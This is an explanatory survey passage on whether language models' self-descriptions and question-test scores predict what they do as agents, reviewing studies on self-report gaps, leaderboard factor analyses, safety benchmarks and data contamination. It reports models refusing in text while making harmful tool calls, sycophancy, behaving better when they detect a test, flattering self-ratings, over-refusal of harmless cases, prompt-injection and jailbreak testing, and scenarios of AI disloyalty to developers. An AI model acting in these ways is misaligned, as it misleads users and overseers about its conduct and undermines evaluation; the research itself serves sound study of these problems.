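A fairer test would compare models with one another, using questions about habits that models have. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very stable and yielded five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for the same five qualities.

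The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain why the correlation was so low. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62 for the human ratings and 0.94 for the questionnaire, so the correlation could have reached √(0.62 × 0.94), or about 0.76, but it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

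Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and models that rated themselves as wordy did not write noticeably longer replies. The self-descriptions were also inconsistent across question formats. When Contreras replaced the rating items with multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one.

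A research team at Google matched the questions and the behaviour more closely still by basing both on the same questionnaire statements (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*). The team turned the statements into claims about how a model usually advises people, and also into scenarios where a user needs advice on two courses of action, one that expresses the trait and one that goes against it. Many of the 25 models rated themselves low on impulsiveness but leaned towards the impulsive option in the scenarios.

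That comparison of levels is hard to interpret, because in some situations almost anyone would advise acting quickly. The full paper of the same title (2026) notes that when human annotators nearly all prefer one action, a mismatch does not show that the model's self-assessment was wrong. But the self-ratings also often failed to predict how the models ranked against each other in the scenarios, and the difficulty of the scenarios affects the ranking much less than the levels.

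### Intentions about a single task

Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Intentions predict them better, with correlations of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements about the task itself, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. The approach comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

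The team tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The honesty task measured calibration and how a model's confidence changed on review. Each questionnaire came in two versions that described contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. In one condition, the model filled in the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with no record of its questionnaire answers. The team did not tell the models to be consistent in either condition.

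The correlations below are averages across the models. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in the shared conversation matched its behaviour in the separate one.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
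| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average across all the scales was 0.40 excluding implicit bias and 0.25 including it. Under the same conditions, the Big Five predicted almost nothing, and no trait did better than 0.07 on the first three tasks, so the choice of questions matters.

Kocielnik and colleagues say that a correlation of 0.40 is in the range found in people. The comparison favours the models, because studies of people usually measure behaviour some time after the intention. Those studies also compare different people, while the correlations here are across runs of one model under different settings.

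Those runs are also less informative than their number suggests. Each correlation rests on about 54 runs, half with each version of the questionnaire. If the two versions produce very different answers, the runs form two clusters, and the difference between the clusters' averages can account for most of the correlation. The team repeated the analysis using the differences between the versions and reports that its main findings held. It could not check the honesty result cleanly, because the two versions describe policies that are not opposites, and it calls that result provisional.

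### Self-knowledge or consistency with earlier text

The sycophancy result shows why agreement between answers and behaviour within one conversation is poor evidence of self-knowledge. In the shared conversation, the models did the task with the questionnaire and their own answers in front of them. When the team removed that text, the models answered the questionnaire similarly (a correlation of 0.59 between conditions) but behaved differently in the task, because the earlier text had changed their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to assess a policy tends to adopt it, even if it would not have followed it otherwise.

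Asking a model about a policy first may help it keep to that policy. But this doesn't help a tester who wants to know how the model treats users who never give it a questionnaire. A safety audit that gave the questionnaire and tested behaviour in the same conversation would make sycophancy look predictable from the answers, even though it isn't predictable from them in ordinary use.

Agreement between separate conversations is better evidence, but only two of the 11 models showed it overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.75 in the same conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B, which had matched the human pattern best in Han's study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas did not help here either. Thirty detailed character descriptions usually made the models' answers more stable between conversations, but they did not create a link with behaviour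 in any model that had lacked one.

A model's answers can be consistently linked to its behaviour without showing self-knowledge. On implicit bias, runs in which the model stated stronger intentions to be unbiased also showed more stereotyped word associations, in both conditions. A tester could predict behaviour by reversing such answers, but they would be wrong as descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute both the stated intentions and the associations to the model's training, which would explain why the inverse link persists across conversations.

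Konrad reaches a similar conclusion in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, using reports about internal states resembling emotions. Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them to report on it. Misleading examples in the prompt shifted the reports towards the answers in those examples. An accurate report under one prompt may therefore depend more on the prompt than on any access the model has to its own workings.

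### Claims of altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, measured altruism in 24 models in three ways. In the association test, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest or other-interest. The score is

P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1

so random sorting gives 0 and a perfect split gives 1. The average was 0.87. This mostly shows that the models know what the words mean, and Andric accepts that the test measures associations between meanings and not unconscious attitudes.

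In the behavioural test, the models chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, three times each. They chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. They also rated themselves on 15 statements, averaging 5.65 out of 7. Andric converts this average to a percentage, (5.65 − 1) / 6 = 77.5%, and concludes that models overstate their altruism by about 12 percentage points.

The 12-point gap doesn't mean much, because ratings and shares of choices are in different units. One scenario offers a choice between keeping $100 and donating all of it. Someone who rates their own generosity at six out of seven can keep the money without contradicting the rating. If Andric had written scenarios with smaller sacrifices, the models would probably have chosen generously more often, and the gap would have shrunk with no change in the models or their self-ratings. Andric also told the models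 that they were advising a friend, and notes that the scenarios therefore measure what a model recommends to others, while the questionnaire concerns the model itself.

The correlation between self-ratings and choices can be calculated even though the two are measured in different units. It was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the study can't rule out either no relation or a fairly strong one. The estimate is higher than the 0 to 0.20 that Dang and colleagues found for people. Some models' self-ratings were still far from their behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B gave itself the lowest rating, equivalent to 45%, but made the generous choice 62% of the time. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% but chose generously 56% of the time.

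High self-ratings may partly reflect a preference for answers that sound good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models invented personalities, so the researchers knew what the right answers were. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers shifted strongly towards what people approve of. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) finds a similar distortion in tests of social bias, especially in chat models and on familiar subjects such as gender and race.

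### Refusals accompanied by tool calls

In *Lumen-bench* (2026), Bonás, Laitz and colleagues compared models' tool calls with what the models wrote about the same request, rather than with general questionnaire answers given beforehand. They gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, in five languages and with different kinds of social pressure. Half the runs included an instruction to refuse unethical requests. The 21 available tools were ordinary office functions. A second model, o4-mini, judged whether each call carried out the harm and whether the text refused or objected.

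Of 194,368 usable runs, 16,822 contained a tool call that could change something and had real details filled in. In 8.57% of those, the model made the harmful call but also refused or objected in its text, which the team calls a say-do gap. When they replayed the calls on a simulated company's records, 69% of these cases changed something.

The chance that a refusal is false has to be calculated from all refusals, most of which came without any tool call, so it differs from the 8.57%. The published counts show only that at least about 0.8% of all refusals and objections came with a harmful call. This lower limit assumes that every run without a harmful call contained a refusal, and the true share is higher if some did not. For Llama 3.1 8B the same calculation gives at least one in ten, so its refusals are far less trustworthy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no harmful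 calls. Gemini, at least, could use the tools, since it completed all 110 legitimate tasks that the team set for comparison.

The rates differ widely by language. They are shares of the runs with a substantive tool call.

| Language | With the instruction to refuse | Without it | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| Spanish | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Portuguese | 9.9% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
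| Hindi | 22.4% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| Mandarin | 40.0% | 10.3% | 16.1% |

The 40% rate for Mandarin comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which accounts for 218 of the 268 cases. Without it, the rate would be 13% (50 of 382). A high rate also doesn't mean more harm. The instruction to refuse reduced harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8% of runs overall, but in Hindi and Mandarin a larger share of the remaining calls came with an objection.

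The automatic judge, o4-mini, adds further uncertainty. One researcher labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them, and agreed with only 14 of the 21 that o4-mini had labelled say-do gaps. Correcting for the judge's errors raises the overall estimate to 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Nobody checked the labels in Hindi or Mandarin, where the rates are highest. Two other models judged a sample of 607 replies and found rates similar to o4-mini's, but models can make the same mistakes.

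Some say-do gaps aren't false self-descriptions. In one case, Qwen3-14B sent a bribe to an environmental inspector, confirmed that it had done so and warned that bribery is illegal. The judge counted this as a gap because the model objected to the request, but the model described its own action accurately. Cases in which a model writes that it refused but acted, according to the records, are more serious failures of self-description. The 8.57% figure does not separate the two kinds of case.

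### When a model recognises the test

A model may answer or behave differently if it detects a test, which can distort the results of both questionnaires and behavioural tests. Questionnaire items about honesty or obedience are easy to recognise as tests, and a model may give the answer a tester would probably approve of. A behavioural test can also look artificial, and the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

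If a model recognises that it is being tested, its self-descriptions can look less or more accurate than they are, depending on which method it recognises. Suppose a model gives in to mistaken users in 30% of ordinary conversations but says it does so in 5%. If it doesn't recognise the behavioural test, the tester will measure 30% and discover the difference. If it does recognise the test and gives in only 5% of the time, the two methods will agree and both will be wrong.

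How often this happens is uncertain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. In some experiments, awareness of a test changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In others, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. What a model learns in training about tests may also affect its behaviour even when it never mentions them, so a transcript without such remarks doesn't show that the model treated the situation as real.

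## Whether scores on the two kinds of test rise together across models

Most of the comparisons so far covered only one or a few models. Public leaderboards list many models' scores on both acting tests and question tests. If the models that answer best also act best, a buyer could choose an agent using only the question tests, which are cheaper to run. The questions on these tests are about science, mathematics, code or the contents of a document, not about the model itself, so a high correlation on a leaderboard is no evidence that models describe themselves accurately.

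### How researchers analyse a table of scores

A leaderboard is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The simplest analysis calculates the correlation between two columns. Researchers often use rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, because ten points on one benchmark may be a much bigger difference than ten points on another.

Factor analysis uses all the columns at once. It treats every score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, called factors, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. With one factor, the formula is

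standardised score = loading × factor + remainder

A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If acting tests had something in common that question tests lack, they would correlate with each other more strongly than the product of their loadings, and the analysis would need a second factor. Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in tables of random numbers the same size as the real table.

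A researcher can also use a table to make predictions by leaving out one model, fitting a formula to the others, and using it to predict the omitted model's score on the test of what it does from its answers to questions. Leaving the model out matters because a formula with enough terms can reproduce the scores of a few known models perfectly and still fail on the next one.

### Predicting agents' scores from cheap questions

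In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to replace four acting tests with a short list of questions. These were SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs; SWE-bench Multimodal, where the fault reports include images; SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a fault; and GAIA, where it researches answers on the web. They estimated that one task from these tests costs between $0.38 and $1.89 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most items in the 19 non-agentic benchmarks they drew on cost less than two cents. All 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $595, while 100 typical questions would cost a dollar or two.

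The method picks 100 items from a pool of 44,238, all with results that closely follow the models' order on the acting test. It picks some for this reason alone, but the others must also carry a lot of information about how the models differ across the whole pool. A regression then turns a model's results on the 100 items into a predicted score. The team repeated the procedure 14 times, each time leaving a different one of the 14 models out of both the choice of items and the regression.

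| Acting test | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

Predicting the full score equally well from a random sample of the acting tasks would cost about 100 times as much. But the saving applies only to each additional model, because someone must first run the other models on the complete acting tests to fit the regression.

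The rankings are better evidence than the small errors that the questions carry information about acting, because a method can have small errors even when it ranks the models almost at random. SWE-bench Verified has the lowest error in the table but also the worst ranking, probably because the models' scores on it were close together. On this benchmark, a competing method called lasso had a rank correlation of only 0.15, yet its average error was only 2.8 points. Across all four benchmarks, one version of lasso had an average rank correlation of 0.00 and was still off by only 7.5 points.

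### Fourteen models and 44,238 items

With so many items and so few models, some items will match the acting scores by luck. Suppose every item in the pool were a coin toss that each model passes or fails at random. Thirteen models can produce 2¹³ = 8,192 different patterns of passes and failures. In 12 of these, every model above some point in the acting ranking passes and every model below it fails. In another 12, the reverse happens, which is just as useful to the method because the regression can give an item a negative weight. The expected number of items that split the ranking perfectly is

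44,238 × 24 / 8,192 ≈ 130

The method could fill its entire list of 100 with meaningless items that look ideal.

Leaving out the fourteenth model guards against chance fits, because items that matched the other 13 models by luck would not predict it. Lasso's average rank correlation fell from 0.99 on the models used to fit it to 0.46 on models left out. PACE's fell less, from 0.91 to 0.81, which means many of its items must carry real information.

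Even so, the test was fairly easy. Eleven of the 14 models have a close relative among the others, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5, and a model is easier to predict when the formula has been fitted partly to its relative's scores. Song and colleagues also tuned several settings on held-out models. If these included the model being predicted, the reported errors are somewhat too low. Fourteen models also give only a rough estimate of any correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

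The evidence is weaker still for claims about particular items. Song and colleagues read the chosen items as a profile of the skills that each acting test demands. Of the 100 items chosen for SWE-bench Verified, which contains only text and code, 65 involve images and only seven involve writing code. Only 25 of the items chosen for SWE-bench Multimodal involve images, although that test includes them. The team's explanation is that visual puzzles separate the leading models most sharply, while most of these models can already handle the coding questions. This is plausible, but it means that the puzzles predict scores because they measure a model's overall strength, not because repairing software resembles solving them. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles would raise its predicted score without making it any better at repairing software.

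A list of 25 items predicted about as well as the list of 100, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. This would also be expected if the items mainly measure overall strength, because a few items would then be enough and it would hardly matter which ones the method selects.

### One factor for both kinds of test

Factor analyses also find a strong general component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, taken from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported no others. The two acting tests had loadings of 0.83 (Terminal-Bench, where the agent works at a command line) and 0.82 (τ-Bench, where it serves customers). The loadings of the eight question tests ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, so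 the acting tests correlate with the general factor about as strongly as the question tests do.

This is good evidence that strong models tend to do well on both kinds of test, but weak evidence that acting requires no separate ability. If the two acting tests shared such an ability, they would correlate at more than 0.83 × 0.82 = 0.68. The extra correlation would appear in only one of the 45 pairs of benchmarks, so parallel analysis could easily miss it.

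Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of psychological puzzles, two of them interactive. The average puzzle score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Correlations were lower between individual games and the question tests that the team had matched with them because both seem to require the same skill. In one game, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. Scores on this game correlated at 0.43 with scores on a question test about long passages. Scores on a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning correlated at 0.24 with scores on a question test of switching between tasks.

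By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these matched pairs should correlate strongly. Ten models are too few to distinguish the correlations from zero or to rule out that they are quite high. An average over many tests is also more reliable than any single test, and this alone would make the 0.86 larger.

### Newer and larger models

Two things can be correlated only because both increase over time. Among children aged six to sixteen, those with bigger feet read better, because both feet and reading ability grow with age. Leaderboards have the same problem, because they mix models released years apart and developers have been improving their models at nearly everything.

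Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. Across the whole leaderboard they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a factor analysis will treat this as a shared ability. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with date, the correlation that remains once date is held fixed is

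(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If the benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with date, their correlation after controlling for date is 0.30 / 0.51, or 0.59. Much of the relation would remain, but it would be a good deal weaker.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 in a study of 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all 12, and some of these are the same model at different reasoning settings. The "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid work, are Terminal-Bench, two versions of the τ-Bench customer-service tests, and GDPval, where judges compare pieces of professional work. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

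In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explain together. (The similar figure from Haznitrama and colleagues is a share of all the variance, so the two are not directly comparable.) Release date explained about half of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

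The 95% interval for this fall of 14.9 points runs from a rise of 5.3 to a fall of 32.7, so we can't tell from this study whether release date inflates the general factor a lot or not at all. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the share fell by 24.1 points, but it started at 90.2%.

Even without the date trend, parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group. They did group together when Zhu kept three factors anyway. GDPval, Terminal-Bench and a harder version of Terminal-Bench had high loadings on one of the three, while the two τ-Bench tests had weaker loadings of 0.50 and 0.54. AA-Omniscience, which tests general knowledge through questions, had a loading of 0.69, higher than either τ-Bench test, so this factor does not simply reflect skill at carrying out tasks.

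Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance in models left out of the fit, while release timing and scale explained 46%. Using three factors instead of the average raised the 77% to 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. The 77% overstates what question tests could do alone, because the 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that withholding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

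Whether to remove the date trend depends on the purpose. Newer models really are better at both answering and acting, so someone who wants an early sign that agents are becoming more capable can use the trend, though it will be reliable only while developers keep improving both. The trend doesn't help a buyer compare two models released in the same month. That buyer needs the relation between scores after adjusting for date, which is weaker.

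Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns examined 19 reasoning tasks, all of them question tests, and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Models' scores on this factor correlated with their number of parameters (R² = 0.474). Removing the effect of size from every task lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves a moderate relation that size does not explain.

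The dominant factor also depended on how Kearns treated the scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, flat near the bottom and again near the top. When Kearns transformed the scores to straighten this curve, the analysis found two large factors rather than one dominant one, explaining 41% and 37% of the shared variance, even before it accounted for model size. A similar transformation of Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share to 92%. The number of abilities that a factor analysis finds can therefore depend on how researchers transform the scores.

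### Safety tests that don't move together

Scores on safety tests show no such general factor. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared one question test with acting tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The question test, R-Judge, has a model read records of agents' actions and decide whether the conduct was unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its tool results, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, covered only five models.

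The team analysed the three larger benchmarks together with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, on the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis on the ranks supported no factor.

The type of test does not explain the disagreement. The two acting tests, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, correlated at −0.33 with each other, while R-Judge correlated at 0.30 with InjecAgent and 0.02 with AgentHarm. A more likely reason is that the tests measure different things, most of them closer to tendencies than to capabilities. A model may refuse harmful requests from its user and still readily follow a planted instruction. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak models. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure, although in R-Judge it labelled 96% of the harmless records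 unsafe.

Scores from different settings did agree when the tests measured a similar tendency. Wang and colleagues also sent the models harmful requests in ordinary chat, disguised with published tricks for getting around refusals. After they adjusted for scores on the knowledge tests, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safe behaviour in chat across 19 models. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests relied on graders from OpenAI's model family. Still, this is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for, in which different methods of measuring one trait agree more closely than similar methods of measuring different traits. Both tests record whether the model complies, so the result does not show that asking models about harmful requests would have predicted whether they comply.

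Models with higher knowledge scores tended to complete more tasks but did not show more restraint. Across 20 models, combined MMLU and GPQA scores correlated at 0.60 with success on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench. This agrees with the leaderboard analyses, and here the predictors were question tests only. The same scores correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave somewhat worse. This correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team enlarged the set from 21 models to 40.

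With seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which seemed to suggest that models that judged harmless conduct correctly were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Correlations from ten or 14 models are only somewhat more stable.

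The choice of score within one benchmark matters as well. R-Judge's share of harmless records correctly recognised, which is the score behind the correlations above, correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU. Its balanced accuracy, which averages performance on harmless and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71. The benchmark's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

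F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

When the proportion of positive records is π = 0.527, a program that labels every record positive without reading it gets an F1 of 0.69. Ranking by F1 would place this program above five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

### A perfect correlation that predicts no single task

Even if scores on the two kinds of test correlate perfectly across models, a tester may be unable to predict from one test whether a model will pass a particular problem on the other. Suppose three models take the same 100 problems, and each problem has one version to answer and one to act out. The first model passes 30 problems on each version, the second 50 and the third 70, but within each model, passing one version of a problem is independent of passing the other.

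| Model | Passed as questions | Passed by acting | Passed in both versions | Success in action after a right answer | Success in action after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70 | 70 | 49 | 70% | 70% |

Across the three models, the correlation between question scores and acting scores is exactly 1, so a buyer could choose the best agent from the questions alone. But once the buyer has chosen model C, its answers don't help predict when it will fail, because its normalised failure lift is zero.

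Pooling the results from all three models would hide this. Of the 150 right answers, 83 (55%) go with a success in action, compared with 67 (45%) of the 150 wrong answers. This difference of about ten points exists only because a right answer is more likely to have come from model C, which is better at both kinds of test. It disappears when the analysis treats each model separately, so it is not evidence that answers predict actions.

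In Slater and colleagues' false-belief experiments, models' scores on the questions poorly predicted which model acted best, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers gave some indication of which tasks it would complete.

Leaderboards can't show whether an individual model's answers predict its actions, because their questions and tasks cover different problems. For example, no question in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, corresponds to a particular software repair in SWE-bench.

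## Checks for test material the models had already seen

Scores on question tests and acting tests can also rise together because models have seen both kinds of test before. Their training data includes published benchmarks, answers and explanations of the scoring. This contamination can distort comparisons between the two methods. A model that remembers the answers to the questions but not the solutions to the tasks will seem to know more than it can put into practice. If it remembers both, its scores on both tests will be similar but won't show much about its ability.

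Test material can affect the results in four ways:

- A model may have memorised the answers. This raises scores on question tests, and also on acting tests if somebody has published a solution. When it describes itself, a model can repeat a typical set of questionnaire answers from its training data.
- A model may know the form of a test and its scoring. This mainly distorts self-descriptions, because a model that knows which answers count as conscientious can give them. It can raise acting scores too, if the model knows what a hidden check looks for.
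- An agent may look up the answer during the test. This raises acting scores, since it takes tools such as web access. Testers usually ask for self-descriptions without giving the model any tools.
- A model may have read a lot about AI systems and repeat it as a description of itself. This affects self-descriptions first. The same text may also change how the model acts, in which case the description could still be accurate.

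### An audit of four questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for familiarity with four psychological questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). They released the paper in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

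| What the model had to do | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | none that is reliable |
| Match an item to the trait it measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error) | 0.44 points | 0.01 points | 1.60 to 1.94 points for guessing |
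| Choose the answer that yields a target score (average error) | 0.45 points | 0.10 points | 1.73 to 2.17 points for guessing |

The team concludes that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated, and that models have memorized the items and can adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. The evidence supports this for a few models, but much of it could come from models understanding the questions rather than having memorized them.

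On average, the models' attempts to write out an item were no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait, which can be written without remembering the item. A language model also rated each attempt from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). On the Big Five Inventory, 17 of the 21 models averaged about 2 or less, while GPT-5 averaged 5.74. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.63 but refused 71% of the requests. Refusals make some of the figures unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's similarity of 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on about three replies, because it refused 97% of those requests.

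The best evidence of memorization is how often models can fill in missing keywords. In one item, the model has to complete "I see myself as someone who is" with the word "reserved". Hundreds of adjectives would fit, and a model that knows what the questionnaire measures still can't tell which one its designers chose. GPT-5 recovered 84% of the keywords in the Big Five Inventory, compared with an average of 34%. Keywords are easier to guess from context in the values questionnaire, which describes people's goals, and even a model near the bottom of the ranking recovered about 41% of them.

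Matching items to traits requires much less memory. The prompt listed the possible traits, and anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "reserved" relates to it. The same knowledge helps with scoring, because agreeing that one is reserved should lower the extraversion score, and the prompt told the models to allow for such reverse-scored items. Comparison with the guessing baselines shows that the models were not answering at random, but not whether they relied on memory or understanding. To find out, the team would have needed newly written items. If models matched those to traits equally well, the 0.94 would not be evidence of contamination.

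How well a model hits a target score also seems to depend little on remembering the items. GPT-5 nano recovered only 34% of the keywords but missed the target by 0.10 points on average, the same as GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 64% and missed by 0.47 points. Across all 21 models, the correlation between keyword recall and target error is −0.23.

This ability is still a problem for questionnaires, because a model that can produce any profile on request could also produce one its developers or users would like. Han, Song and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, but did not test whether models aim for a particular score when asked to describe themselves. They leave the effect on questionnaire results to future work. Memorised items are unlikely to be the main reason that self-ratings fail to match behaviour, because Contreras used newly written items and still found an average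 correlation of only 0.09 between the two.

### Repeating what people write about AI

Training data contains news, research and fiction about AI systems, and a model asked whether it would resist being shut down could draw its answer from any of these. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The closest experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

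Each model then chose between a harmful and an acceptable action in 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The team had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matched scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
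|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

In the matched scenarios, the models may partly have repeated memorised answers, since there were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The other scenarios are better evidence, and in those, documents about well-behaved AI cut harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while documents about badly behaved AI made no difference. Some of the effect remained after further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made harmful choices in 9% of the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

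Text about AI can therefore change what a model says it would do. The models in the experiment were too small to work as agents and only chose between written options, so it doesn't show that the resulting self-descriptions are false.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 configurations of larger models predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better still (0.35).

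These self-descriptions seem to be about AI assistants in general. The models may be repeating text they were all trained on, but the study doesn't trace the answers to any source. They may also give similar answers because developers train assistants in similar ways, or because the models can infer how an assistant would probably behave.

Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This difference is hard to explain by repetition of web text alone, because ordinary writing about AI made harmful choices more common in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The flattering self-descriptions may come from later training as assistants.

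Other research suggests that some self-descriptions contain information about the particular model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict its own behaviour and did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. General text about AI would not explain this advantage, though van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence overall mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states correctly but usually fail.

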